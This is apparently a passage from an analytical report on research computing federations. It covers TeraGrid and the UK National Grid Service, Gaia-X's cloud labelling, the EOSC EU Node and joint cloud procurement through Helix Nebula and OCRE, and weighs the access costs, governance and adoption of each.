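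The sites had practical reasons for their resistance. Each had its own users, who wanted a stable machine and didn't care about TeraGrid's common tools. Small sites had few staff to install and maintain extra software, and large ones complained that consulting everyone slowed them down. Staff also spent a lot of time on conference calls and email, yet often failed to record decisions, so they repeated the same arguments months later.

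Ordinary users saw little of this, but people who worked with several sites noticed it. Portal developers had to settle the same questions with each site in turn. One developer found the overhead considerable even though the project dealt with only four of the nine sites.

The sites also wanted to keep their own names and users, which made TeraGrid's user numbers hard to interpret. According to one staff member, the count doubled in spring 2006 because TeraGrid began including existing machines at the Illinois and San Diego centres. Most users of those machines noticed only that they had to change their projects and allocations.

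TeraGrid did benefit its staff, many of whom named cooperation between the centres as one of its main successes, and an unexpected one. They knew colleagues and machines at other centres, and could direct a scientist to the centre that suited the problem.

Some of the rivalry came from NSF's short funding cycles rather than from federation itself. One of the outside experts argued that infrastructure needs ten-year funding and that NSF should stop reopening the competition every few years. The LHC grid had less of this problem because its members had no shared budget to compete for. In this respect, a multinational federation can be easier to run than a national one.

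### The certificate that many researchers never got

UK researchers needed a digital certificate, of the kind that LHC physicists used, before they could queue for time on the NGS. Voss and colleagues found that getting the certificate was the main hurdle and that many researchers never got past it.

How hard it was to get a certificate depended partly on where people worked, because the local offices that checked applicants' identity set their own rules. Staff at one office would ask an undergraduate to justify the request and get authorisation from the director of studies. As on the LHC grid, the certificate alone gave no access to computing, but researchers were used to getting a password and starting work. One interviewee pointed out that it was easier to use a free computer at your own university.

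Voss and colleagues also heard of users who shared certificates because getting their own was so much trouble. This undermined the security that certificates were supposed to provide, because a site could no longer tell which user had run a job.

Newhouse and colleagues report that no group using certificates was satisfied with its arrangements. The groups complained about ease of use rather than speed, and the rules for issuing certificates were causing more trouble as collaborations spread across national borders.

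Neither UK team counted how many people began an application and gave up, so the size of this loss is unknown. Certificates didn't keep the LHC physicists away, so they probably deterred mainly researchers who had another computer to use, or who weren't yet sure a grid would help them.

People who did get a certificate still had to set up their files and settings again on each NGS machine. Several groups told Newhouse and colleagues that "Always something doesn't work", and many had stopped expecting services to be up and used whichever ones responded. Licences were a growing problem too. A project might own only a few licences for a commercial program and have no good way to move them between machines. If an industrial partner used software licensed for academics, the supplier could blacklist both.

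Childers, Liming and Foster (2008) heard similar complaints about Globus, a widely used set of grid software components that their own community developed. They interviewed 30 people in scientific computing, including some who had never used Globus, for *Perspectives on Distributed Computing*, published by Argonne. One interview is headed "It would take forever for a biologist to get this machinery working". Other headings concern time lost to failures, the difficulty of noticing that something has broken, and inconsistent interfaces between sites.

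Some of the people Childers and colleagues interviewed were enthusiastic. The headings also include a performance improvement from days to seconds and a service that could give its users fresh data more often because of the grid. Childers and colleagues sorted the 30 interviewees into four types: scientists, developers who build tools for one field, providers of general computing services, and developers of general-purpose technology. They advise software developers to work with each type differently. This is sensible advice for anyone planning a shared facility, because a command that suits a systems administrator may be useless to a biologist the facility is meant to attract.

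### Too few people to ask

Many UK researchers never got as far as the certificate because they didn't know what was on offer. Voss and colleagues found that people were consistently more aware of their own institution's services than of equivalent services elsewhere, even national ones. They tended to hear about the national services from colleagues or at events and to teach themselves to use them. Some university computing departments knew little more than the researchers did. One member of a research computing group complained that the IT staff who should have referred researchers to it didn't always know it existed.

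Researchers also contacted the specialists only after they had won a grant and run into a computing problem, and by then the budget had no money for support. A shared facility may therefore lose a project a year or more before the project would run its first job, when someone writes the budget without knowing that the facility exists.

Interviewees in both UK studies wanted experts who would sit down with scientists and work on their particular programs. University computing departments once had such experts, but one staff member said technical support had since crowded out help with applications. Newhouse and colleagues found that some projects with money for training duplicated existing courses because they didn't know about them. They recommended a funded advice service backed by experts, and considered simple lists of tools worse than nothing because the lists go out of date and mislead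 people. They also doubted that placing a specialist in every research group could work on a large scale.

TeraGrid had the same shortage of staff time. Its staff could give close attention to a few large projects or some attention to thousands of small ones. They usually favoured the large projects, which kept the machines busy and whose users could answer many of their own questions. NSF wanted more disciplines to take part, but each newcomer needed more help and used less computing time.

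### Science gateways

TeraGrid's main answer to the difficulty of getting access was the science gateway, a web portal or program that submits jobs for researchers in one field, as the WeNMR portals do on the European grid. Katz notes that a gateway needs a developer who understands the field, the machines and the software. One team then does the work of getting access for a whole community, so each laboratory doesn't have to.

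TeraGrid had 21 gateways in mid-2007, and Zimmerman and Finholt interviewed people from eight of them. Staff often named the gateways among TeraGrid's successes, but that success was still mostly hoped for. Most gateways had few users, who used little computing time. The 2006 figures include about 500 people who came through gateways, more than a fifth of all users counted, but TeraGrid relied on each gateway's own count for that number.

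Gateways also fitted badly with procedures that TeraGrid had designed for individual account holders. Sites wanted to know who was running jobs on their machines, but a gateway might submit jobs for hundreds of people. In the UK, Voss and colleagues also found that identifying and accounting for such users was a significant obstacle.

Interviewees in SUPER disagreed about portals. Some projects had used them to let people with little technical knowledge do common tasks, while others found them too inflexible. Even the heaviest TeraGrid users wanted portals to keep track of data and jobs spread over several machines. Some also hoped that portals would help them work with experimentalists, who would never have used a supercomputer directly.

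### Whom the interviewers missed

These studies are better evidence of what annoyed users than of how many people stayed away. The interviewees had agreed to take part, and most already worked on projects connected with shared computing. Of the 26 individual TeraGrid users interviewed, 24 belonged to projects with medium or large allocations. Zimmerman and Finholt chose them because such projects accounted for most use. Their survey sample included only active users and the leaders of active projects. It left out anyone who had given up at the application form, so the survey probably understates how hard it was to get access.

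Zimmerman and Finholt could conclude little about people who used other supercomputers because they had only three interviews. The later *Survey of cyberinfrastructure needs and interests of NSF-funded principal investigators* was meant to fill this gap for TeraGrid's successor. It targeted potential users whom the many surveys of TeraGrid users had missed. Childers and colleagues say their 30 interviewees may not be representative.

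Some of those who worked on SUPER received funding through the NGS or OMII-UK, which supplied grid software, so they had an interest in recommending more investment in software and support. But they had no reason to exaggerate complaints about their own services, which makes the criticism more credible than the proposed remedy. None of the teams recorded how many hours users spent on certificates, applications or moving programs, so their work can't give a figure for the access cost *A*. The findings do show that this cost had several parts, and that users faced some of them again at every new site.

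### After TeraGrid

Some of these complaints concern technology that has since improved. When Voss and colleagues did their interviews, UK universities were adopting Shibboleth, which lets people log in to outside services with their university account. Developers were already connecting it to the certificate system, and the NGS had started sending staff to register whole research groups at their workplaces. In the United States, NSF replaced TeraGrid with XSEDE in 2011 and XSEDE with ACCESS in 2022. Researchers at many universities can now log in to ACCESS through their home institution.

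Moving programs between machines stayed hard for longer. In slides from around the end of TeraGrid, Katz describes every high-performance system as unique. Virtualisation, which packages a program with its own software environment, slowed many high-performance programs too much. Containers, a lighter way to do this, have since made moving programs easier, but a program tuned for one machine may still run poorly on another.

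Use also remained concentrated. *Measuring TeraGrid* (2011), which analysed jobs across the whole federation, found that small groups of users dominated the workload. *Measuring XSEDE* found that many basic usage patterns were the same under both programmes, although XSEDE had more users and a significantly different share of students. Many people still used the machines only briefly, but a growing portion of projects showed signs of more sustained use. This growth is a modest sign that newcomers were staying, and a better one than a rise in registrations.

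Better software can do less about queues than about users' other complaints. When time on a powerful machine is free and researchers want more of it than is available, the operator has to ration it, so users will wait for an allocation, for a job to start, or both.

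## Gaia-X: a federation of cloud providers

Customers of a commercial cloud pay for what they use, so they rarely have to apply for computing time or queue behind other users. In 2019 Germany and France proposed to link clouds of this kind in a federation called Gaia-X, so that Europeans would depend less on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Seven years later, Gaia-X is an association in Brussels that writes rules for other companies' clouds and data exchanges and labels services that meet those rules, but it doesn't run a cloud itself.

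### From a European cloud to a rulebook

Germany announced Gaia-X, with French backing, on 29 October 2019. The news site Rappler reported that the plan would reduce dependence on American cloud networks, and that Peter Altmaier, then Germany's economy minister, hoped to regain "digital sovereignty". People use the phrase loosely, but here it means roughly that Europeans control their own data and the computers that hold it, whatever foreign companies or governments want.

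The German government's plan for Gaia-X was more modest than the European rival to Amazon that many people imagined. Its *Common digital infrastructure for Europe* explained in 2020 that Gaia-X should link existing offers through open interfaces and standards rather than create a product to compete with them.

The 22 founding members disagreed about the aim. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, recalls in *Full steam ahead towards a true multi-cloud offering* that in the first months some members described Gaia-X as an "Airbus of the cloud", while others expected a sovereign cloud or a federation of existing services. Their interests differed too. The French members included three cloud companies, OVH, Outscale and Scaleway, which wanted customers. The German members were mostly large industrial firms, such as BMW and Volkswagen, which by Scaleway's account mainly used non-European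 clouds. A carmaker that is content with its American cloud has little use for a European substitute, but it may well want common rules for exchanging data with its suppliers.

Francesco Bonfiglio became chief executive in March 2021. As he described the plan in an interview with the AI Now Institute, no single European provider could match the range and coverage of an American giant, but a federation of them could, and most customers didn't need unlimited capacity anyway. In May 2021 an official at the German economy ministry told Tagesspiegel Background (2021) that he expected the first Gaia-X applications to be running by the end of the year.

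By December 2022 the aim had narrowed. In a media kit from that month, Gaia-X (2022) quotes Bonfiglio as saying that the association "is not a market operator" and that it sets standards and develops software. His successor, Ulrich Ahle, has emphasized data spaces, in which companies exchange data under common rules while keeping control of their own. Computer Weekly's *EU promotes plan to usurp US Big Tech with digital market* reports from the association's November 2024 summit that a senior German official thought it was impossible to copy the American clouds because it would cost too much.

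Bonfiglio would now set up two bodies, one to write the standard and a company to build and sell services. Gaia-X had only the first, so it depended on its members, many of whom competed with each other, to turn the standard into services people could buy.

### Who decides

Committees of members draft the rules, and a board of directors approves them, along with every new label. Scaleway's representative attended weekly board meetings, and almost ten of the company's 300 to 350 employees worked on Gaia-X part-time in the first year. By 2021 there were about 100 meetings a month, and Scaleway estimated that even four to eight of its roughly 400 employees working full-time could not have kept up.

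Unlike the LHC grid's board meetings, Gaia-X's meetings took engineers away from the products that small companies had to sell. This kind of governance work takes a small member almost as much time as a large one, so it was hardest on the small European providers that Gaia-X was supposed to help.

Scaleway had left by the time it wrote this, but people with less at stake agreed. In ITPro's *Gaia-X*, Paul McKay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called the federation's governance "positively byzantine" and said that too many voices had kept the members from agreeing on what to deliver.

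Some members also hold several roles. CISPE, a trade association of cloud providers, sits on the board and chairs the committee that writes the compliance rules. It also runs one of the clearing houses that check services and the main catalogue of labelled services. Providers can use its code of conduct as proof that they meet some of the criteria. This probably speeds up the work, but it means one association helps write the rules, check compliance and advertise the results.

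### The American members

Gaia-X grew from 22 members to 310 by November 2021, according to Computer Weekly, and the new members included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The board had to decide on the first wave of applications in April 2021. Scaleway accepted that American clouds already serving Europe could join, but it wanted criteria that would exclude some foreign companies, naming Palantir and Huawei. It threatened to leave if non-European companies could help run the board, and its representative vetoed one decision on that question.

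Bonfiglio says competition rules required open membership. When rival companies agree on a common standard, customers may start to demand it, and a competitor that had no part in writing it could lose business. Competition authorities are therefore wary of standards bodies that shut rivals out. Bonfiglio still thinks admitting everyone was right, and that the mistake was letting lobbies inside and outside the association remove or weaken requirements.

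The legal argument explains why the American companies could join, but it doesn't settle how much influence they should have had. Gaia-X kept non-European companies off its board and later reserved its highest label for providers with headquarters in the EU, but it put no similar limit on committee work. Scaleway says the big companies' "tech diplomats" sent the technical committees more proposals and comments than the smaller members could answer.

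The big companies also had an indirect route to the board, through trade associations. After the June 2021 election, OVH was the only cloud company left on the board, where four telecoms operators also had seats. Three trade associations, CISPE, Digital Europe and Bitkom, joined the board, and Scaleway objected that this gave their non-European members access to Gaia-X's political leadership.

Scaleway announced on 18 November 2021, the first day of that year's summit, that it would not renew its membership. Frank Karlitschek, who founded the German collaboration-software company Nextcloud, made much the same complaint. EuroStack, which campaigns for European technology, quotes him as saying that the American companies had hijacked Gaia-X by "flooding it with documents and regulations". Yet Gaia-X had chosen Nextcloud's software over American products for collaboration among its members,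 according to Nextcloud.

Other critics of the American clouds stayed in Gaia-X. Urban, Kronlage-Dammers and colleagues (2021) replied to Scaleway in *SCS* a week after it left. They were building the Sovereign Cloud Stack, open-source software for running a cloud, and still thought Gaia-X could produce trustworthy data exchanges under common rules.

Scaleway and Nextcloud both compete with the companies they accuse, and neither has published a count of committee comments by company. So it is hard to tell whether the American members stalled the work, or whether an association with 310 members and no agreed aim would have stalled anyway. Bonfiglio's remark about weakened requirements is better evidence, because he defends the decision to admit everyone. The American members probably did not fully control the rules, since they would hardly have approved a top label that they could never get.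 But the label may not have hurt them much. Ahle told Channel Dive at the November 2025 summit that American clouds can serve about 90% of the market, and that the highest label is for the rest.

In *European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2026), Andreas Baur treats it as a paradox that Gaia-X admitted the American companies whose dominance it meant to contest. Baur argues that dependence on these companies changed the project. Gaia-X developed a hybrid form of governance and now pursues sovereignty in a broad sense, through "compliance by design". On this reading, Europeans gain control by setting conditions on the clouds they use, whoever owns them.

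### How a service gets its label

The conditions come in four levels. Gaia-X set out the current ones in version 3.0 of its compliance rules, released in May 2026.

| Level | Who vouches for the service | Main added condition |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Compliance | The provider, in signed statements that software checks | None |
| Label Level 1 | The provider, in signed statements that software checks | EU data protection law applies, and customers can choose a contract under European law |
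| Label Level 2 | Outside auditors, for many of the criteria | Audit |
| Label Level 3 | Outside auditors, for many of the criteria | The provider has its headquarters in the EU |

T-Systems' *Gaia-X Compliance meets Open Telekom Cloud* describes how the Deutsche Telekom subsidiary took a storage service in the Open Telekom Cloud through the Gaia-X compliance process. The company first needs an electronic signature or seal that ties its statements to its legal identity. It then gathers the security and data protection certificates it already holds. These cover many of the more than 50 Gaia-X criteria, because most of the criteria come from existing schemes.

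Next, the company describes the service in a fixed, machine-readable vocabulary. It has to give the contract terms, the location of the data centre, the largest file a customer can store, and the legal entities that own and maintain the service. T-Systems produced more than 30 separate statements for this one storage service. It had to sign each one and is legally liable for their contents.

T-Systems then bundled the statements and sent them to a digital clearing house, an organisation that runs Gaia-X's checking software. T-Systems operates a clearing house itself, but it used one run by Gaia-X's laboratory so that others would trust the result. The software checked 40 criteria in about ten seconds and returned a Level 1 label, a signed file that anyone can inspect.

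The software is this fast because it checks only whether the statements are plausible. Gaia-X calls this validation, as distinct from verification, which uses evidence to establish that they are true. A false statement in the right format could therefore pass at Level 1. If Gaia-X later discovers this, it marks the provider's signing key as untrusted.

At Levels 2 and 3, a provider needs an outside auditor's attestation or a certificate under a recognised standard, but a signed statement is enough for some criteria even at Level 3, such as offering a binding contract. For now, a signed statement is also enough for any criterion for which Gaia-X recognises fewer than two standards. A service built on other services gets no higher a level than the weakest one it depends on, so a European program that runs on an American cloud can't reach Level 3.

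Under Gaia-X's labels, the provider handles certification, which it is better able to do than the users of the research grids were. But the rules change more often than planned. Gaia-X aims to update them every 18 months, yet it released seven versions between April 2024 and May 2026. T-Systems got its label under the June 2024 version, and Gaia-X has released five more versions since. After a revision, providers can usually stay on the old rules for up to a year.

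### What a customer gains

Buyers can look up labelled services in a catalogue that the company Cloud Data Engine runs for CISPE and describes in *CDE Cataloguing* (2026). They can filter services by location, type and label, and compare providers' signed statements in a common format. This could save weeks of questionnaires for a hospital or bank that must show its regulator where its data are and who can access them.

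Level 3 adds some protection against foreign law. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the data is stored in Europe. Catherine Jestin, who chairs Gaia-X's board and runs digital technology at Airbus, told Channel Dive that she likes working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but doesn't use them for Airbus's most critical applications.

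The label doesn't give customers a federated cloud. They still choose a provider, sign its contract, pay its price and adapt their programs to its systems. Providers must offer a way to get stored data out and document its limits, but a program may not run on another provider's cloud without changes. In the simple model of the user's choice, the label removes the part of the access cost *A* that comes from time spent vetting a supplier, but doesn't change the price. This saves little time for a buyer who isn't worried about foreign law, and that buyer can also go directly to OVHcloud without knowing about Gaia-X.

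European law could have made the label matter more. Bonfiglio says the European Commission strongly believed in Gaia-X but couldn't make a private association's standard compulsory. The EU has been preparing its own certification scheme for cloud security since 2019, but the Commission had not adopted it as of June 2026. Gaia-X says it may adapt its criteria once the scheme is final.

### Adoption

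The number of labelled services has grown slowly. Institut Mines-Télécom, a group of French engineering schools, reports that an earlier CISPE catalogue opened with more than 500 services. CISPE dates the first Gaia-X catalogue to the 2022 and 2023 summits. CISPE later promised up to 3,000 services by November 2025. heise online's *The dead live longer* reported the promise as a boost for a project repeatedly declared dead.

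In November 2025, Ahle announced 600 services from 15 providers, a fifth of the promised maximum, and a new target of 1,000 by the end of the year. In its June 2026 magazine, Gaia-X (2026) still counts "600+". The number of services with the top label, Level 3, has grown faster, though from a small base. ITdaily's *A Label for Sovereignty* lists nine from five companies at the November 2025 summit, and the June magazine lists 14, about 2% of the catalogue.

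All of these figures count what providers offer. Nobody appears to have published independent figures for how many customers pay for labelled services, how much work they run on them, or how many sales a label brought in, and Gaia-X's own figures don't cover these either. Even if customer figures existed, they could include customers who chose a service for reasons other than its label. For example, T-Systems notes that a European satellite data service already stores its images on the storage service described above, but nothing suggests that the label was the reason.

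Outside analysts offer a little evidence on demand for Gaia-X, most of it old and unfavourable. Forrester's *Gaia-X And The Sovereign Cloud* concluded, from interviews with customers and market participants, that Gaia-X had failed to launch meaningful cloud services. It also credited the project with drawing attention to data sovereignty and so speeding up the American companies' sovereignty plans. An analyst at IDC, another research firm, told ITPro that companies cared about sovereignty when asked, but knew less about Gaia-X than the EU would like.

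Market shares are also a poor test. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), published in June with its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act, finds that the big American companies' share of the European cloud market grew from around half in 2017 to two thirds in 2021, while European providers' share nearly halved. Scaleway cites market research in which the European share falls from 27% to under 16% over the same years. Bonfiglio reports a fall from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, which is inconsistent with both. Most of the decline happened before Gaia-X had any labels to award, so the project can't have caused it.

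In its assessment, the Commission finds that the EU still has no framework for encouraging the use of European cloud services, although the share of EU businesses that buy cloud services rose from 18% in 2014 to 53% in 2025. Gaia-X had been writing common criteria for sovereign cloud services for five years, but in December 2025 the member states' governments were still asking for such criteria, so they evidently didn't think its labels were enough.

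### The car industry's data exchange

Gaia-X's defenders answer that a standard should be judged by what people build on it. Few users of a data exchange will open the catalogue, and Ahle has long argued that Europe's chance lies in exchanges between businesses. The June magazine reports more than 200 use cases in Gaia-X's flagship projects, but they are at very different stages. For example, it describes a health project moving from a reference design to working components. Gaia-X also lists economically sustainable operation among its priorities for data spaces, which suggests that many of them can't yet cover their costs.

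Catena-X, the car industry's data space, is the strongest evidence in Gaia-X's favour. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to share information about parts, such as the carbon emissions from making them. A non-profit association writes the rules, and a company, Cofinity-X, was the first to run the service. This division is close to the one Bonfiglio wishes Gaia-X had made. According to Deutsche Telekom, Catena-X's founding members put their own money into it. Cofinity-X says the architecture is based on reference designs by Gaia-X and the International Data Spaces Association, a separate organisation.

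Suppliers have a strong reason to join because their customers require it. T-Systems reports that BMW and Ford now do, and that eight of the ten largest suppliers in the German-speaking countries have registered. Automotive World's *Catena-X* gives a target of more than 1,000 new suppliers for 2025. According to TelecomDrive's *T-Systems brings Ford's suppliers in Catena-X* (2026), T-Systems was connecting about 70 of Ford's suppliers in May 2026 so that Ford could collect their carbon data.

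Catena-X can also spare companies a wait for approval to export industrial data from China. China restricts some of these exports, and approval can take up to five months and is not guaranteed. Catena-X (2026) says its system lets a company create one battery passport, a digital record of a battery's origin and contents, that satisfies both Chinese and European rules. After a pilot, it planned to start operations in China in mid-November 2026.

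These figures come from Catena-X and from companies that sell connections to it, and they count registrations and targets rather than data exchanged. Still, Catena-X has large customers that insist on its use, which the catalogue of labelled clouds has never had. It's less clear how much Gaia-X contributed. The carmakers took design ideas from it, but they themselves provided the money, set up the operating company and pressed suppliers to join. They might have built something similar from the International Data Spaces Association's design alone.

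Catena-X also provides little evidence about whether Europeans want European clouds. It moves data between companies, and Ahle accepts that most data spaces can run on American or Chinese clouds. Gaia-X's founders wanted to reduce dependence on those clouds in 2019, but a supplier can send Ford its carbon figures through Catena-X without reducing that dependence.

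## The European Open Science Cloud and the joint purchase of commercial cloud

Gaia-X leaves customers to find and pay for the services it labels. European research bodies have tried two more direct ways of getting cloud services to scientists across borders. The European Commission, national governments and research organisations have spent ten years on the European Open Science Cloud (EOSC), a federation of data and computing services. CERN, and later the association that links Europe's national research networks, bought capacity from commercial suppliers on behalf of many institutions. Joint buying gave researchers access to working machines years sooner than EOSC did, but it did less for their data, and little remained when the contracts ended.

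### A decade of preparation

The Commission proposed EOSC in April 2016 and launched it in Vienna in November 2018, with a web portal that listed services from existing providers. EOSC is at least as much about data as about computing. The EOSC Association's *Phasing out Strategy for the EOSC Partnership* (2026) describes its aim as letting researchers find, combine and reuse data, tools and services across Europe. Computing matters partly because analysing a large data set where it is stored is often easier than moving it.

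Three parties govern EOSC. The Commission pays for much of the central work, national governments send representatives to a steering board, and the EOSC Association, founded in 2020, represents universities, research institutes and other organisations that hold data or run services. In 2021 the Commission and the association formed a partnership under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. The EOSC Association (2023) describes this as the start of a second phase of development that lasts until 2030.

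The Commission had the money but didn't own the national data centres, which had no common rules, so the Commission and the centres all had to agree on what they were building. According to the EOSC Association (2024), around 400 volunteers worked in task forces to reach consensus on key concepts. In 2023, seven years after the Commission's proposal, the association was still running workshops on what a "node" was. The word now means roughly a country, research field or institution that offers services to the federation under common rules.

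If each of those volunteers gave one day a month, they contributed 4,800 days a year, or about 22 full-time jobs. Their employers paid for that time, so it wouldn't appear in any EOSC budget. Some of this work was unavoidable, because a search engine can't cover hundreds of data archives unless the people who run them agree on compatible ways to describe their contents. But a researcher who just needs a virtual machine gains nothing from such an agreement.

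### What a researcher can do on the EU Node

The European Commission bought the EOSC EU Node while the association was still discussing nodes. The Commission's notice, *EOSC Procurement's Award Notice in TED*, lists three contracts. A consortium led by Greece's Athena Research Center, with the EGI Foundation as a member, won the contract for the login system, catalogues and accounting. The Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center in Poland won the other two, for the machines and for applications such as file sharing. The Commission planned to open the node in stages between January and July 2024, but opened it in October. In *EOSC EU Node*, Szegedi (2026), the Commission official who presents the project, puts the purchase at €30 million for three years.

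When a researcher logs in with her university account, the node reads her role from the university's records and assigns her to one of four access groups. Her group determines how many credits she gets to spend on services. Under the European Commission's *Access Policy*, the two lower groups get no credits and no virtual machines. The next gets 1,000 credits and small virtual machines. Members of the top group get 2,000 credits each, plus 6,000 for a group project, and only they can use GPUs. If the university has recorded her role wrongly, she has to ask it for a correction before contacting the node's helpdesk.

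She can then store and share files, run interactive notebooks, start virtual machines and move large data sets. According to the European Commission, a group project's credits can keep a machine with four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, about the size of an ordinary laptop, running around the clock. Coordinators of EU-funded projects can apply for more, as the Commission's *Up to 40,000 Credits for EC-Funded Projects* (2026) explains.

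This removes most of the obstacles that users of TeraGrid and the UK's National Grid Service described. A new user doesn't have to write a proposal, wait for a committee or apply for a certificate. In the simple model of the user's choice, the access cost *A* and the delay *D* are close to zero for someone whose university account works.

The difficulty is that the machines are small. Since October 2026 the largest has had 64 virtual processors and one GPU, so nobody can train a large model or run a big simulation there. Someone who needs less computing power may already have a laptop, a departmental server or a university cluster. The node suits people whose needs fall in between, and people who have lost their own computing capacity. The European Commission's *Bridging Europe's Open Science Area* cites the British Library, which used the node to rebuild its capacity after a cyberattack.

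### How much they use it

The European Commission's *The EOSC EU Node at EOSC Symposium 2025* (2025) reports about 4,000 users after the first year. Its *EOSC EU Node Unveils the Florence Release at the EOSC Symposium 2026* (2026) reports 6,300 registered users by October 2026, so the second year added about 2,300, fewer than the first. Szegedi describes adoption as rapid and estimates that the platform could serve two million researchers. On that estimate, about 0.3% of them have registered.

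The number of credits handed out rose much faster, from 2.5 million by November 2025 to 7.7 million by October 2026. But the Commission sets the size of each allocation and raised these amounts during the node's life, so the total can triple without anyone running more programs. It had also awarded EU-funded projects 22 vouchers for up to 40,000 credits each. These account for at most 880,000 credits, or 11% of the total, so most credits went to ordinary individual and group accounts, where some may sit unspent.

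A better indicator is the number of active cloud projects, which the Commission puts at around 110 a month. Spread evenly over 36 months, €30 million is about €833,000 a month, or €7,600 for each active project. This greatly overstates what a project costs, because the same contracts pay for file storage, notebooks, a catalogue of more than 190 million research objects and the systems that connect other nodes. Even if cloud projects accounted for only a tenth of the money, each would cost about €760 a month. Commercial suppliers rent out a laptop-sized virtual machine for roughly €50 to €150 a month, though some projects use much larger ones.

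However, the European Commission's *EOSC EU Node Contractors Meet in Athens to Review Progress* (2026) reports that use of the node rose significantly over the previous year. The platform was available 99.5% of the time, so unreliability is unlikely to be keeping researchers away.

Some users may doubt that the service will last. Participants in feedback sessions told the European Commission that long-term adoption would depend on confidence in the service's continuity, clear rules on credits and reassurance about how long their data would be kept. Such doubt is reasonable, because the current contracts are due to end in February 2027 and the Commission announced the winner of the next one, the Open Science Commons Consortium, only on 5 November 2026. In 2025 the Commission introduced "perpetual" file storage, meaning storage for the lifetime of the node.

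No official evaluation establishes how useful the node is. The European Commission's *Evaluation study on excellent science in the European framework programmes* (2024) includes a report on the EOSC partnership, but it came out in the year the node opened, too early to judge its use. ERA-LEARN's *European Partnerships in the Interim Evaluation of Horizon Europe* summarises a 2025 assessment of all the EU's research partnerships. It praises them for pooling resources and criticises their complexity, bureaucracy and lack of resources. An expert report that the Commission published in September 2026 calls the node a major operational milestone, but it is about open-access publishing policy and relies on the node's first-year figures.

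### Joining up the other nodes

The EU Node is supposed to be one entry point among many. The EOSC Beyond project tested this design with ten pilot nodes and, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, helped move EOSC from a centralised model to a network of autonomous nodes. By November 2025, 13 candidates had joined the first wave and ten had enrolled. They had already demonstrated a single login and shared file storage across nodes. The Commission said then that the remaining work was mostly legal and organisational, and described enrolment as resource-intensive.

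That work took most of another year. The federation went into production in October 2026 with 14 nodes and 124 services, according to *EOSC Symposium 2026* (2026) by EOSC CZ, the initiative's Czech branch. That is a modest start, at about nine services per node, and like the catalogue of Gaia-X labels, the count measures what providers offer.

The best argument for this federation is that it supports work one supplier couldn't do. In the MCVAL project, several medical centres test AI models for prostate cancer screening on sensitive patient data. Privacy law makes it hard to copy such records into one cloud, so a common login and common rules help researchers work across the centres. Another project, Galaxy, lets four scientific communities run shared workflows on distributed machines without programming.

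So far these are demonstrations. Klaus Tochtermann, president of the EOSC Association, told the October 2026 symposium that the task for the coming year was to show that scientists could use the federation to solve problems they couldn't solve without it. The partnership that built the federation is approaching its end. The association finished the first version of the phasing-out plan in March 2026, seven months before the federation opened. According to CORDIS, negotiations over the EU's next research programme are reshaping how EOSC will be governed after 2027.

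### Buying from commercial suppliers together

CERN and nine other research organisations, including Germany's DESY laboratory and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, began a project in January 2016 to buy commercial cloud services jointly. The project, Helix Nebula Science Cloud, had just over €5 million to spend, mostly from an EU grant. The buyers wanted commercial clouds that would work with their own data centres, accept researchers' existing logins and connect to the academic network.

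No supplier sold quite that, so they used pre-commercial procurement, in which buyers pay several companies to develop competing solutions and drop the weaker ones at each stage. Four groups of companies wrote designs in late 2016, three built prototypes in 2017, and two ran larger pilots in 2018, one led by T-Systems and the other by the engineering company RHEA. The project ended that December. Even if the whole budget had gone on processor time, at two cents a core-hour it would have bought only about 265 million hours, roughly 3% of what EGI's high-throughput sites delivered in 2025.

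The follow-up project, Open Clouds for Research Environments (OCRE), dropped the custom development. GÉANT, the association of Europe's national research networks, led it from January 2019, with CERN as a partner. OCRE ran one large tender and signed framework contracts, which set suppliers' terms of sale without committing anyone to buy. Universities and institutes in about 40 countries could then order from these suppliers without running a full tender of their own. The EU also provided €9.5 million to encourage use, some of it as vouchers that researchers could spend with the suppliers. Cloud credits for AI alignment research work much like these vouchers.

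The advantage of a framework comes from spreading the cost of a tender. Suppose that a separate tender costs each institution *T* staff days, the joint tender costs *J* days in all, and each order under it costs *c* days. For *n* institutions, buying jointly saves work when

*n* × *T* > *J* + *n* × *c*

or *n* > *J* / (*T* − *c*). With invented figures of 40 days for a separate tender, 700 for the joint one and five for an order, the framework pays off once more than 20 institutions use it. The researcher also waits weeks for an order rather than months for a tender.

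Even with a framework contract, an institution has to follow its own purchasing rules when it orders, and may have to invite the listed suppliers to compete. Its lawyers also have to decide whether personal data can go to a given company. That decision became harder in July 2020, when the EU's highest court struck down the main legal arrangement for sending such data to the United States. The ruling mattered to OCRE's customers because OCRE's suppliers included resellers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

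Cloud suppliers also charge for moving data out. If a project moves *V* gigabytes at a fee of *e* per gigabyte, renting costs *p* × *H* + *e* × *V*, and a free shared facility becomes the better choice at

*H* = (*A* + *D* − *e* × *V*) / *p*

Moving 100 terabytes out of the cloud at eight cents a gigabyte costs $8,000. In the earlier example, with entry costs of $14,800 and a rental price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, that fee lowers the break-even point from 5,401 GPU-hours to about 2,480. GÉANT's buyers could negotiate waivers that a single laboratory would struggle to get. From January 2027 the EU's Data Act will also ban charges for switching to another provider, although providers may still pass on their costs for transfers between clouds that a customer uses at the same time.

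Researchers' habits are harder to change through negotiation. A university cluster looks free to the people who use it, whereas a cloud bill comes out of their grant. Vouchers cover that bill for a while, so voucher spending is weak evidence of lasting demand. Use of EGI's cloud fell when the schemes that paid for cross-border access ended, and the same could happen to any commercial cloud that researchers use only because someone else pays. Ordinary spending under a framework may also include purchases that universities would have made anyway.

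### What had to be agreed first

| Scheme | Work began | Researchers could use it | Agreement needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOSC EU Node | 2016, with EOSC itself | October 2024 | EOSC's aims and governance, then a Commission tender |
| Helix Nebula Science Cloud | January 2016 | Tests in 2017, pilots in 2018 | One specification for ten buyers |
| OCRE | January 2019 | 2021 | One set of contract terms for about 40 countries |

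Judging EOSC by its eight years is partly unfair, because its founders were trying to change how European scientists share data, and the earlier portal already pointed to working services. The node itself opened only months after the Commission chose contractors. Its second tender, the European Commission's *Managed Services for the EOSC EU Node 2026* (2026), appeared on 29 May 2026 and produced a winner 160 days later. The Commission could move this fast because it was a single buyer with its own budget. It also used the same method as joint buyers, a four-year framework from which it can order services as needed.

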